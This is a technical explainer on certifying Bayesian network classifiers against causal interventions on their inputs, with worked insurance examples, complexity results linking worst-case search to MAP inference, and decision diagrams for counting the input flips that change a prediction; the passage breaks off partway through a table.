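# Certifying Bayesian network classifiers against interventions on their inputs

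## Bayesian networks, classifiers and interventions

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a set of small probability tables, which together determine the probability of every combination of values of a group of variables. Bayesian networks are commonly used for classification. For example, a network can give the probability of an accident based on a driver's age and record, and a cut-off turns that probability into a label such as "high risk". People who build a classifier usually estimate its error rate from past cases. The estimate stays good only while new cases arise in the same way as the old ones. That often changes, for example when drivers find out what lowers a premium, a hospital changes its prescription policy, or a firm starts selling in another country.

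*Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska, 2021) proposed a check that an auditor can run before the classifier goes into use. The auditor writes a causal model of the inputs and the outcome, lists the changes to that model that seem plausible, and computes a guaranteed upper bound on how often a bad event (such as a risky driver passing as safe) could occur under those changes.

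### A network small enough to check by hand

Their motivating case is an insurer that offers lower premiums to drivers who have taken a driving class. Cut down to three yes-or-no variables, it asks whether a driver is risk-seeking, whether the driver took the class, and whether the driver has an accident in the coming year. One arrow runs from risk attitude to class, because cautious people sign up more often, and another runs from risk attitude to accident. To keep things simple, suppose that the class teaches nobody anything, so that there is no arrow from class to accident. With made-up numbers:

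| | Cautious drivers | Risk-seeking drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all drivers | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability of taking the class | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Probability of an accident | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The graph must be directed and acyclic, meaning that every connection is an arrow and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. The variables with an arrow into a given variable are its *parents*. Each variable has a *conditional probability table*, which gives the probability of each of its values for each combination of its parents' values. Risk attitude has no parents here, so its table is just the first row.

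To get the probability of a complete case, multiply one entry from each table. A risk-seeking driver who takes the class and has an accident turns up with probability 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.012. In general, writing $\mathrm{pa}_i$ for the values of the parents of variable $i$,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i).$$

A missing arrow is an assumption: in this network, class and accident are independent among drivers with the same attitude. Five probabilities therefore determine the whole distribution, whereas three unrestricted yes-or-no variables would need seven. The reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. The standard car-insurance benchmark, INSURANCE, has 27 variables with two to five values each, according to bnlearn's *Insurance evaluation network (synthetic) data set* (bnlearn is a software package for Bayesian networks). These allow about 26 trillion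 possible cases. The network describes their distribution with 52 arrows and 1,008 parameters, according to bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*.

### From a probability to a decision

The insurer knows whether a driver took the class but not the driver's risk attitude. To find the accident probability, it therefore sums the joint probabilities over both attitudes and divides by the share of drivers who made the same choice about the class. The result is 0.036 / 0.52, or about 7%, for drivers who took the class and 0.114 / 0.48, or about 24%, for those who did not. Labeling a driver high risk when this probability is at least 20% turns the network into a classifier, which labels drivers who took the class low risk and all others high risk. The false negatives, drivers who are labeled low risk and then have an accident, make up 3.6% of all drivers.

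Most networks used as classifiers have a simpler structure than this one. In *naive Bayes*, the class variable (the thing to predict) is the parent of every input, and there are no other arrows. The inputs in such a network are therefore independent of one another given the class. Real inputs rarely are, but Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt (1997) noted in *Bayesian Network Classifiers* that naive Bayes was competitive with C4.5, then a state-of-the-art method.

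Each input multiplies the odds by its own factor. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) give the example of a university that admits applicants based on four yes-or-no inputs. The prior probability of admission is 0.30, so the odds start at 0.43. One applicant has no work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has the expected grades. The lack of work experience multiplies the odds by 0.04/0.90, and the other three inputs multiply them by 3.5, 2.7 and 8.8. The final odds are 1.57, or a probability of 0.61. This is above the threshold of 0.50, so the applicant is admitted.

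Shih and colleagues describe applicants by four yes-or-no inputs and list all 16 possible combinations. The classifier admits six, with probabilities from 0.56 to 0.997, and rejects the other ten, with probabilities from 0.0002 to 0.29. Applying the threshold removes the differences within each group, so the applicants at 0.56 and 0.997 get the same decision. The resulting fixed map from input values to a predicted class is called the *decision function*. With discrete inputs, this map is a finite list that completely describes what the classifier does, regardless of how the map was produced.

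Classifiers with quite different probabilities can have the same decision function. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, which dates from 2003, Chan and Darwiche (2012) consider a naive Bayes network that diagnoses pregnancy from three tests with a threshold of 0.90. Its prior probability of pregnancy is 0.87. They show that the prior could lie anywhere from 0.684 to 0.970 without changing the decision for any combination of test results. The decisions would also stay the same if the urine test's false-negative rate fell from 27% to 10% and its false-positive rate fell from 10.7% to 5%.

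To assess how well the decisions will perform, we can therefore ignore the classifier's internal probabilities, as long as the probability is only compared with a threshold and the classifier is not refitted in the meantime. The first condition fails for an insurer that prices in proportion to risk, which needs more than a two-class decision function.

### The classifier and the world it works in

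Newcomers often confuse the trained classifier with the *causal model*, because both can be Bayesian networks. The causal model is a Bayesian network whose arrows stand for causes, and it describes how drivers, classes and accidents come about in the world. The auditor tests the classifier inside the causal model.

A naive Bayes classifier for the toy example would have a single arrow, from accident to class. Its tables would hold the overall accident rate, 15%, and the probability of having taken the class, 24% for drivers who have an accident and 57% for those who don't. These give the same accident probabilities as before, 7% for drivers who took the class and 24% for those who didn't, so the decision function is also the same. The network is therefore a sound classifier, but it is clearly wrong as a causal model, because reading the arrow causally would imply that preventing all accidents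 would raise attendance at driving classes from 52% to 57%.

The difference also shows if the share of risk-seeking drivers rises from 40% to 60%. In the causal model, only one of the three tables changes. In the naive Bayes network, both tables change, with the accident rate becoming 20% and the figures for class attendance dropping to 17% and 43%. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) gives the general form of this asymmetry for a cause and its effect. An intervention on the cause alters one factor if the distribution is written in the causal direction, and often both if it is written in the reverse direction.

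Wang and colleagues use separate models for the classifier and the causal relationships in their case study. The classifier is a naive Bayes network that uses the driver's age, driving history and make of car to predict whether the medical cost of a claim will exceed a thousand. These inputs have three, three and five values, so the classifier amounts to a list of 45 decisions. The causal model is INSURANCE with all its 27 variables. The edge between age and medical cost runs from cost to age in the classifier and from age to cost in INSURANCE. Driving history has two parents in INSURANCE, risk aversion and driving skill, but no children, so it helps to predict the cost without causing it. A driver who hides an old accident therefore changes the prediction but not the cost of the injury. The make of car does affect the cost, through the airbags and the sturdiness of the body.

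Wang and colleagues' method requires only a classifier's decision function, so the classifier need not be a Bayesian network. It could also be a random forest or a binarized neural network (a network whose internal values take only two levels).

### Seeing and setting

Pearl (2013; first presented in 1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, contrasts a report that somebody has read a barometer with a report that somebody has forced its needle to the same reading. Ordinary conditional probability treats both reports alike, although only the first helps predict a storm. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) describes the difference in terms of data, where observing means selecting the existing cases that have a certain value and intervening means generating new cases from a different distribution.

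Pearl's notation for the second operation is $do(X=x)$. A *do-intervention* sets a variable to one fixed value for everyone, regardless of what would normally have determined it. In the graph, the arrows into that variable disappear. In the product formula, its table drops out and the other factors stay:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid do(X_k=x_k'))=\prod_{i\neq k}P(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\quad\text{if } x_k=x_k',$$

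and the probability is zero for any case in which the variable has some other value. Only variables downstream of $X_k$ can be affected. A randomized drug trial aims at this kind of intervention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out, because a coin flip replaces everything that normally decides who takes the drug.

In the insurer example, 7% of drivers who chose the class have an accident. If the law made the class compulsory, nobody would drive any worse, but the accident rate among those who took it would be 15%, the rate for all drivers, because attendance would no longer distinguish careful drivers from reckless ones. The decision function would still label everyone who attended as low risk, so false negatives would rise from 3.6% of drivers to 15%.

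If the insurer had known the driver's risk attitude, the distinction would not have mattered. Pearl shows that once a variable's parents are known, the probabilities in the rest of the network are the same whether the variable took its value naturally or was set by an intervention. A risk-seeking driver has a 30% chance of an accident either way.

None of this follows from data on the three variables alone. A model with the first arrow reversed, so that the class affects the attitude and the attitude affects accidents, can reproduce the original distribution exactly if its probability tables are chosen suitably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these two shapes among the graphs that cannot be distinguished by observed independences. In the second model, the class makes people more careful, and making it compulsory would reduce the accident rate to 7%. The same records are therefore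 consistent with a false-negative rate of either 15% or 7%, depending on the direction of the first arrow.

A causal model contains much more information than an ordinary network with the same graph. For a network on three yes-or-no variables with seven parameters, *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) counts 18 possible do-interventions on one or two variables, and 30 more numbers needed to describe their results without causal assumptions. According to *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025), the arrows can be called "causal" because the distributions computed for interventions match what one would expect to happen on intervening in the real system. An auditor has to argue for that match from domain knowledge or experiments.

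### One mechanism at a time

Wang and colleagues consider a subtler change than forcing everybody into a class: the discount becomes known, and more risk-seeking drivers sign up for the class. Suppose their attendance rises from 10% to 80%, which is the rate for cautious drivers. This changes the table for the class (a *parametric intervention*) but not the rest of the network, and brings false negatives to 12%. An intervention can also change which variables a variable depends on (a *structural intervention*).

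All these calculations replace one table and keep the others. The principle of *independent causal mechanisms* justifies this: each table describes a separate process in the world, and changing one process does not by itself alter the rest. The variables themselves may still be strongly correlated, as class and accident are here. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) adds the hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms at once.

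The assumption that an intervention leaves the other tables unchanged usually holds, but it can fail. Cheap insurance might tempt risk-seeking drivers to drive more, and their accident probability might rise from 30% to 35%. If everyone also takes the class, false negatives reach 17%, which exceeds the 15% limit an auditor would have announced after allowing only the class table to change. The auditor can avoid this error by letting the accident table vary too, but only if they anticipate that it might change. Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025), in *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, ask the more basic question of what could justify treating a real action as an intervention in a causal model, and look for an answer in assumptions of symmetry.

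With a decision function, a causal model and a list of tables that might change, the auditor can ask precisely how bad the decisions can get if the way these inputs are generated changes. For the toy network, where only the class table can change, the auditor can work out the answer by hand. False negatives cannot outnumber accidents, the class has no effect on accidents, and making the class compulsory turns every accident into a false negative, so the worst case is 15%. In a network of 27 variables, where several tables may change together and some changes affect the outcome as well as the prediction, nobody can find the worst case by inspection.

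## What is certified: the worst case over a set of interventions

Before a computer can search for the worst case, the auditor has to specify which tables of the causal model may change, how freely, and what counts as a bad event. Wang and colleagues turn these choices into a maximization problem, whose solution is the highest probability that the bad event can reach under any allowed change.

### The intervention set

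Write the causal model as $\mathcal N=(\mathcal G,\Theta)$, where $\mathcal G$ is the graph and $\Theta$ is the collection of all its conditional probability tables. The auditor picks a group of variables $W$ whose tables may change. A *parametric intervention* on $W$ swaps in new tables $\theta'_W$ and leaves the graph alone:

$$\mathcal N[\theta'_W]=(\mathcal G,\Theta').$$

Each variable keeps its parents, so a new table has the same rows as the old table, with one row for each combination of the parents' values. The entries can be anything from 0 to 1 as long as every row sums to 1. In the three-variable network of drivers, classes and accidents, the table for the class has one row for cautious drivers and one for risk-seeking drivers, so a parametric intervention on it sets two attendance rates. Making the class compulsory sets both to 100%. Every do-intervention likewise gives the same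 value probability 1 in every row of the table.

A *structural intervention* gives the variables in $W$ new parents as well as new tables. Suppose the insurer advertises its discount only to drivers under 25. Attendance then depends on age as well as on risk attitude. A table without separate rows for young and old drivers cannot represent this, so the auditor has to add an arrow from age to class. Wang and colleagues allow any new set of parents, as long as the arrows form no cycle.

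The *intervention set* contains all the interventions that the auditor considers plausible. Usually this means every valid table for the chosen variables:

$$\mathcal I[W]=\{\,\mathcal N[\theta'_W] : \theta'_W \text{ is a valid choice of tables for } W\,\}.$$

For a structural set, the auditor names the new parents in advance, and the set contains every table that fits them. If the new parents include the old ones, the structural set contains the whole parametric set, because a table with the same row for every value of a parent does not depend on that parent. The reverse does not hold. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) notes the same limit in a related framework, where interventions that add parents can lead outside the set even though it contains every change to the mechanisms of the chosen variables. A bound over parametric interventions therefore does not cover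 cases where people start to act on information that they ignore in the causal model.

In another respect these sets are very broad. $\mathcal I[W]$ includes a world in which every risk-seeking driver takes the class and no cautious driver does, which nobody expects to see. Including it can make a certificate harder to get but cannot make it wrong, because a bound that holds for the whole set also holds for every part of it. An auditor might prefer to assume that attendance changes by at most 20 percentage points. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) studies the same maximum when each table may vary only within a stated set of distributions, called a *credal set*.

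### The event and its worst-case probability

A false negative involves the classifier's prediction, which is not a variable in the causal model. Wang and colleagues therefore add a node $\hat Y$ for the prediction. Its parents are all of the classifier's inputs $X$, and its table contains only ones and zeros:

$$P(\hat Y=\hat y\mid X=x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat y=F(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

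where $F$ is the decision function. The result is the *augmented network*, written $\mathcal N_F$. The table of $\hat Y$ never changes, since the classifier stays the same while the world around it shifts.

The new node has no children. People do react to the classifier, for example by taking a course to get a discount, but the model represents this as an intervention on the course rather than as an arrow from the prediction. Such an arrow would create a cycle, because the course is an input to the prediction.

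With both $Y$ and $\hat Y$ in one network, the auditor can write a classifier's mistakes as ordinary events. A false negative is $e=(Y=1,\hat Y=0)$: the true class is 1 and the prediction is 0. The *worst-case event probability* is

$$\mathrm{IntRob}(\mathcal I,e)=\max_{\mathcal N'\in\mathcal I}P_{\mathcal N'}(e).$$

IntRob is short for interventional robustness, although a higher value means a less robust classifier. In the three-variable network, IntRob for false negatives is 15%, the figure from the earlier hand calculation.

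This is a share of all drivers, not of the drivers who have accidents. Statisticians usually use "false-negative rate" for the second quantity, and the two can differ greatly. Before any intervention, false negatives make up 3.6% of all drivers but 24% of the 15% who have an accident. When everyone takes the class, the figures are 15% and 100%. (The preprint by Wang and colleagues calls the corresponding quantity for false positives a "rate"; the published version corrects this to "probability".) Converting one share into the other is easy here because changes in attendance don't change the number of accidents. If an intervention also changes the number of accidents, the two shares can peak under different interventions, and a bound on the first has to be converted with care.

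The maximum also yields a minimum. An event is least likely when its complement $\bar e$ is most likely, so

$$\min_{\mathcal N'\in\mathcal I}P_{\mathcal N'}(e)=1-\max_{\mathcal N'\in\mathcal I}P_{\mathcal N'}(\bar e).$$

An auditor can use this to bound how far the rate of a decision may rise or fall. Suppose the insurer enters a new market where the share of risk-seeking drivers is unknown but each type of driver behaves as before. In the current market, the classifier labels 52% of drivers low risk. In the new one, it would label at most 80% low risk, if all drivers are cautious, and at most 90% high risk, if all are risk-seeking. The low-risk share would therefore be at least 10%, so it can rise by at most 28 percentage points and fall by at most 42.

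The same step works with only an upper bound on the maximum. If the probability of a high-risk label provably never exceeds $U$, the probability of a low-risk label never drops below $1-U$. The complement of a false negative covers three combinations of $Y$ and $\hat Y$, but the definition requires an event that fixes the values of certain variables. Adding a binary node that equals 1 exactly when a false negative occurs solves this.

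### Certified, refuted or undecided

The auditor fixes a threshold $\epsilon$ before the check, such as a false-negative probability of 10%. The classifier is robust to the intervention set if the worst-case event probability is at most $\epsilon$. Computing this maximum exactly is usually infeasible in a large network, so the check uses a proven upper bound $U$ and a lower bound $L$ that a specific intervention, the *witness*, attains.

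If $U\le\epsilon$, the check certifies the classifier, meaning that no intervention in the set can push the event's probability above the threshold. If $L>\epsilon$, it refutes the claim of robustness, and the witness is the counterexample. If $L\le\epsilon<U$, the check is inconclusive. For one intervention set on the INSURANCE network, Wang and colleagues place the worst-case false-negative probability between 0.1181 and 0.1276. With these bounds, an auditor can issue a certificate at a threshold of 0.13 and must refuse it at 0.11, but cannot decide either way at 0.12.

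When a check ends in refutation, the auditor can see which tables the witness changes and ask whether anyone would really behave that way. If the witness has cautious drivers avoiding a free class, the intervention set may be too large, and the classifier might still be certified over a smaller, well-justified set. When a check is undecided, there is no witness to examine. The classifier may be safe but the upper bound too loose to prove it, or the search may have missed a worse intervention. The auditor can look for better bounds, but raising the threshold afterwards would defeat the purpose of fixing it.

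### An example where do-interventions miss the worst case

It is tempting to shrink the problem by considering only do-interventions, since there are far fewer of them. Wang and colleagues constructed a small insurance example to show what can go wrong. Its variables are the driver's age (over or under 25), risk attitude, car (budget or luxury), attendance at a driving class, and accidents. The accident probabilities are:

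| | Class, luxury car | Class, budget car | No class, luxury car | No class, budget car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking drivers | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Cautious drivers | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The insurer labels drivers low risk if they have taken the class and drive the "right" car for their age: a budget car for those under 25 and a luxury car for those over 25. The bad event is a low-risk label followed by an accident, and the threshold is 0.1. The tables for the car and the class may change. In the original network, the car depends on age and risk attitude, and the class depends on risk attitude.

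In the worst case, everybody takes the class, all drivers over 25 choose luxury cars and all drivers under 25 choose budget cars. Everyone then gets the low-risk label, and every accident is a false negative. With 30% risk-seeking drivers in each age group, the accident probabilities are

$$\text{over 25: } 0.3\times0.40+0.7\times0.01=0.127,$$
$$\text{under 25: } 0.3\times0.30+0.7\times0.05=0.125.$$

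If the two age groups are equally large, the average is 0.126, which is above the threshold, so the classifier is not robust. No other intervention on these two tables can give a higher average, because only one combination of car and class receives the low-risk label for each age, and a driver who chooses any other combination adds nothing to the probability of the bad event.

The table by Wang and colleagues gives no age distribution, and its column headings put the share of risk-seeking drivers at 0.7, which would give 0.254 in this calculation. Equal age groups and a share of 0.3 reproduce both of their results, so the headings are probably swapped.

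A do-intervention has to give everyone the same car. If all drivers take the class and drive luxury cars, only those over 25 are low risk according to the rule, and the event has a probability of $0.5\times0.127=0.0635$. With budget cars for everyone it is $0.5\times0.125=0.0625$. Wang and colleagues report 0.0635 as the worst do-intervention. That is correct if the intervention must set both variables. Making the class compulsory and leaving people's choice of car alone is slightly worse:

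$$0.5\,(0.3\times0.7\times0.40+0.7\times0.3\times0.01)+0.5\,(0.3\times0.8\times0.30+0.7\times0.2\times0.05)\approx0.083.$$

Here 0.7 and 0.3 are the shares of risk-seeking and cautious drivers over 25 who already have luxury cars, and 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of those under 25 who already have budget cars. Their conclusion survives, since 0.083 is still below 0.1. An auditor who checked only do-interventions would pass a classifier that fails. (A first-order sensitivity estimate, which adds up the effects of separate changes, makes the same mistake.)

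Do-interventions miss the worst case because the insurer's rule treats young and old drivers differently, so drivers who game it have to choose their car according to their age. Replacing the car's conditional probability table allows this, whereas a do-intervention assigns everyone the same car.

A change to the example shows why structural interventions also matter. Suppose the causal model had no arrow from age to car, so the choice of car could depend only on risk attitude. The worst parametric intervention would then put every risk-seeking driver in a luxury car and every cautious driver in a budget car, with everyone taking the class. The event would have a probability of $0.3\times0.5\times0.40+0.7\times0.5\times0.05=0.0775$, and the classifier would pass. Adding the arrow from age to car brings the worst case back to 0.126, so the insurer would get a certificate only if the auditor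 did not consider that arrow.

### Why it is enough to consider deterministic interventions

Attendance rates can be any value between 0 and 1, so even the smallest intervention set is infinite. The search becomes finite because at least one worst-case intervention is always *deterministic*, meaning that every row of every replaced table puts all its probability on one value.

The reason is visible in the three-variable network. Let $a$ be the attendance rate of risk-seeking drivers and $b$ that of cautious drivers. The probability of a false negative is

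$$0.4\times0.30\times a+0.6\times0.05\times b=0.12a+0.03b.$$

This is linear in each rate, so it reaches its maximum with each rate at either 0 or 1, and here both are 1.

In general, the probability of an event is a sum of products with one product for each complete case, and each product contains exactly one entry from each table. No product can contain two entries from the same row. If all other rows stay fixed, the event probability therefore depends on the row for parent values $u$ of variable $V$ as

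$$P(e)=c_0+\sum_{v}\theta_{v\mid u}\,c_v,$$

where $\theta_{v\mid u}$ is the probability of value $v$ in that row and the numbers $c_0$ and $c_v$ do not depend on the row. The entries of the row sum to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the $c_v$. Moving all the weight to the largest $c_v$ can never lower it. Starting from any worst-case intervention, one can treat its rows one after another in this way and end with a deterministic intervention that is just as bad.

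Functions with this property are called *multilinear*, meaning that they are linear in each row separately but not in all rows together. When both the car and the class can change, some products contain an entry from each of the two tables, and the worst setting of one row can depend on what the other rows contain. The auditor therefore cannot find the worst setting of each row in isolation and combine the results.

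The argument also holds only if the intervention set allows every possible row. If risk-seeking drivers' attendance could rise only to 50%, the worst case would be 50%, the end of the permitted range, rather than 100%.

The number of deterministic interventions is finite but can be very large. A deterministic table assigns one value to each combination of the parents' values. A yes-or-no variable with $k$ yes-or-no parents has $2^k$ rows and $2^{2^k}$ deterministic tables. That makes 4 tables with one parent, 256 with three, and about 4.3 billion with five. With several variables, these numbers multiply. In the example with the two cars, the car's table has four rows and the class table has two, so there are $16\times4=64$ deterministic interventions, compared with 4 ways of fixing both variables for everyone. A person could check all 64. For an intervention set that covers six variables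 of INSURANCE and 248 parameters, Wang and colleagues count about $10^{36}$ deterministic interventions. A computer that tested a billion of these per second would need about $3\times10^{19}$ years.

### How hard the exact answer is

A clever algorithm might avoid checking every intervention. To find out how much such an algorithm could achieve, Wang and colleagues relate the problem to *MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference*, a much older problem about Bayesian networks. MAP inference asks which values of some chosen variables have the highest joint probability with the given evidence, after summing over all other variables. Wang and colleagues prove that each problem can be converted into the other without making the network too much larger.

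A MAP problem can be turned into a worst-case problem by adding two nodes for each chosen variable. One is a "guess" with no parents and the same possible values as the variable, and the other is a "match" node that is true when the guess equals the variable. The auditor intervenes on the guesses, and the event is that all matches are true and the evidence holds. For example, MAP inference might be used to find which choice about the driving class is most probable in combination with an accident. Of all drivers, 3.6% took the class and had an accident, which is the event probability when the guess is "class", and 11.4% had an accident without taking it, which is the event probability when the guess is "no class". The worst-case event probability is therefore 0.114, and the intervention that attains it puts all its weight on "no class", the MAP answer.

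The other direction turns each row of a changeable table into a variable. In the three-variable network, introduce one coin flip that decides whether cautious drivers take the class and another that decides it for risk-seeking drivers. The class node copies whichever coin applies to the driver. Each pair of coin results has a probability of 1/4 and corresponds to one deterministic intervention. MAP inference over the two coins, with a false negative as the evidence, compares four values:

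| Cautious drivers | Risk-seeking drivers | False-negative probability under the intervention | Joint probability with the coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the class | take the class | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| do not | take the class | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| take the class | do not | 0.03 | 0.0075 |
| do not | do not | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the third column divided by 4, so the same row has the largest value in both, and multiplying the MAP value by 4 gives the worst case.

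Done naively, this makes the tables grow exponentially. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents has eight rows, so it would need eight coins as additional parents, and its table would grow from 8 rows to 2,048. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a knockout tournament. The value of the first original parent selects one coin from each of four pairs, the value of the second selects one from each of the two remaining pairs, and the value of the third selects one of the last two coins. This takes seven selector nodes with eight rows each. The new tables stay polynomial in the size of the old ones, and the network's *treewidth*, a measure of how densely connected it is, at most doubles. Converting in the opposite direction, from MAP to the worst case, increases the treewidth by at most two.

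The link between the problems can also be understood in terms of decisions. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (2012) describes MAP inference as a "blind decision problem", in which the decision maker sees none of the random outcomes before choosing. In a parametric intervention on the car's table, the decision maker chooses after seeing the driver's age and attitude. With the coins, the decision becomes blind because the decision maker commits in advance to a separate choice for every combination of age and attitude.

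MAP inference is very hard, and because of the two reductions, the worst-case problem is equally hard. Park and Darwiche (2011) proved in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* that MAP inference is complete for a class called NP<sup>PP</sup>. The name reflects two sources of difficulty. NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check. For a proposed intervention, checking means computing the probability of the event, which is already a hard counting problem in a general network. PP is the class for problems of this kind, such as whether a logical formula is true for more than half of all possible inputs. A problem belongs to NP<sup>PP</sup> if checking a solution would be easy given what *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) calls a "magic sub-routine" that answers PP questions in a single step.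 *MAP Complexity Results and Approximation Methods* (2013) explains that MAP inference combines the counting involved in ordinary probability queries with the optimization involved in finding the most probable complete case.

Many practical networks are sparse enough that computing a single probability is fast, but searching for the worst intervention can still be hard. *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (2010) shows that MAP inference remains NP-hard for networks of treewidth 2 in which every variable has two values. By the reduction, the worst-case problem is NP-hard at a treewidth of at most 4. An auditor with a simple causal model can therefore easily compute the false-negative probability for any one intervention but may still have no efficient general method for finding the worst one.

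Approximating the worst case is also hard. Park and Darwiche show that MAP inference cannot be approximated effectively even on *polytrees*, networks in which at most one path connects any two nodes. Adding the guess and match nodes to a polytree leaves it a polytree, so the result also applies to worst-case problems on polytrees. Unless P = NP, any method that is fast on all polytrees must therefore give loose bounds on some of them.

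These results concern the hardest networks of a given kind, and a particular audit may well be easy, as in the two-car example. Park and Darwiche addressed the hardness with best-effort approximations, which gave accurate MAP estimates in many of their experiments. An auditor can use such an estimate as a witness, because it corresponds to a concrete intervention. If that intervention pushes the event's probability above the threshold, the classifier has failed. Otherwise, a worse intervention may still exist, and only a proven upper bound can rule that out.

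## Certifying single decisions with decision diagrams

A bound on how often a bad event can occur requires a causal model, which people can dispute. A simpler guarantee needs only the decision function. It covers a single case, such as one driver's application, and specifies which changes to the input values would leave the predicted class the same. Applicants misreport information and clerks mistype it, so an insurer may want to know which predictions a single wrong entry could reverse.

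Suppose an insurer uses naive Bayes to predict whether a driver is high risk from three warning signs. Each input multiplies the odds by a factor, so on a logarithmic scale each input adds a fixed amount, its *weight of evidence*:

| | Sign present (1) | Sign absent (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Past accident | +2 | −1 |
| Speeding ticket | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| No driving class | +1 | −1 |

The prior log-odds are −1, which corresponds to 27% high-risk drivers, and the label is "high risk" if the total score is above 0. A driver with all three signs, written (1,1,1), scores −1 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5. Flipping one input lowers this score by 3, 2 or 2, so no single flip changes the label. A driver with a past accident but neither of the other signs, (1,0,0), scores −0.5 and is labeled low risk. One speeding ticket would raise the score to 1.5 and change the label to high risk.

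In a naive Bayes classifier with yes-or-no inputs, applying the most damaging flips first finds the fewest needed to change the decision. This method fails when the effect of one input depends on the others, and it does not help with questions about all cases at once. A *decision diagram* handles both situations. It is a graph that tests one input at a time, in a fixed order, and ends in the predicted class.

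### Building the diagram

A decision tree for three yes-or-no inputs has seven test nodes, and each additional input roughly doubles that number. Chan and Darwiche keep the diagram smaller by merging nodes that have the same decisions below them.

Once some inputs are known, the rest of the problem is a smaller naive Bayes classifier with the running score as its prior. A driver with an accident and no ticket has a running score of 0.5, and a driver with a ticket and no accident has −0.5. The only remaining input is the driving class, which adds 1 or −1. For any running score above −1 and up to 1, the label is "high risk" without the class and "low risk" with it. Both drivers' scores are in this *equivalence interval*, so their paths can lead to the same node.

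The algorithm computes these intervals from the leaves up. The high-risk leaf has the interval of all scores above 0, and the low-risk leaf has the interval of all other scores. For a node with branches $e$ that add the weights $w_e$,

$$I(\text{node})=\bigcap_{e}\{x : x+w_e\in I(\text{child}_e)\}.$$

Whenever the algorithm reaches a new running score, it looks through the intervals it has stored for that level, and builds a new node only if none of them contains the score. In the example, after dropping nodes whose branches all lead to the same class, four test nodes remain:

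| Node | Input tested | Next step if 1 | Next step if 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Past accident | B | C |
| B | Speeding ticket | high risk | D |
| C | Speeding ticket | D | low risk |
| D | No driving class | high risk | low risk |

The diagram shows that a driver is classified as high risk if at least two of the three signs are present, a rule that is hard to see in the weights.

### How large the diagrams become

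With $n$ yes-or-no inputs, there are $2^k$ ways to fill in the first $k$ and $2^{n-k}$ ways to fill in the rest. As the running score from the first $k$ inputs rises, each combination of the remaining inputs switches from negative to positive once, so at most $2^{n-k}+1$ different decision functions can remain. The level after the first $k$ inputs therefore has at most $\min(2^k, 2^{n-k}+1)$ nodes. This bound is largest about halfway down, so the whole diagram grows like $2^{n/2}$ instead of $2^n$.

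Chan and Darwiche concluded that classifiers with up to 50 inputs are manageable, and many of their actual diagrams were far smaller than the bound. For a mushroom classifier with 22 inputs and about $10^{14}$ possible cases, the bound was $10^8$ nodes, and the smallest diagram they found had 43,638. The worst input order they tried gave a diagram only about twice the size of the best.

No method can quickly build a decision diagram for every naive Bayes classifier unless P = NP. Shih and colleagues prove this using the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, the classifier has an even prior and three inputs, each of which adds or subtracts one of the numbers. Flipping every input reverses the sign of the total, so if no total were 0, exactly half of the eight cases would be positive. Because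 3 = 2 + 1, two cases have a total of 0, and only three are positive. Counting the positive cases takes one pass through a decision diagram, so a fast way to build diagrams would also give a fast way to decide whether a list of numbers can be divided evenly.

Many networks have hidden variables between the class and the inputs, so the inputs no longer contribute separate amounts. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2019), in *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs*, extended the method to such networks, and Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, a master's thesis, sets out the details. Suppose a hidden yes-or-no variable $H$ separates the untested inputs $v$ from both the class and the tested inputs $u$, meaning that once $H$ is known, neither of these gives any further information about $v$. With threshold $t$, the decision is then positive exactly when

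$$a_0\,P(v\mid H{=}0)+a_1\,P(v\mid H{=}1)\ge 0,\qquad a_h=P(c,h\mid u)-t\,P(h\mid u).$$

The tested inputs affect the result only through $a_0$ and $a_1$. If these have the same sign, the decision is already settled. Otherwise, the decision depends on which of them is positive and on their ratio, so the algorithm can again merge nodes using intervals of a single number.

The algorithm has to branch on the whole block of inputs between one such hidden variable and the next, as an ordinary tree would, and this can be slow. Shih compiled one network with 27 of its inputs in 11 seconds and with 30 of them in 2,487 seconds, because the largest block grew from 10 inputs to 21. Even the larger diagram had only 4,154 nodes. A different network with 38 inputs took about 25 hours to compile and produced a diagram with 22,508 nodes. The auditor has to compile the diagram only once and can then use it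 for any number of questions.

### Finding the fewest flips

To find how many inputs must change before a given case gets a different label, start at the leaves. A leaf with the opposite label needs 0 flips, and a leaf with the same label needs infinitely many, because no path continues from it. At every other node, the case can follow the branch for its own value at no cost or switch to the other branch at the cost of one flip:

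$$r(\text{node})=\min\{\,r(\text{own branch}),\;1+r(\text{other branch})\,\}.$$

The table applies this to both drivers.

| Node | Flips for (1,1,1) | Flips for (1,0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| D | min(∞, 1 + 0) = 1 | min(∞, 1 + 0) = 1 |
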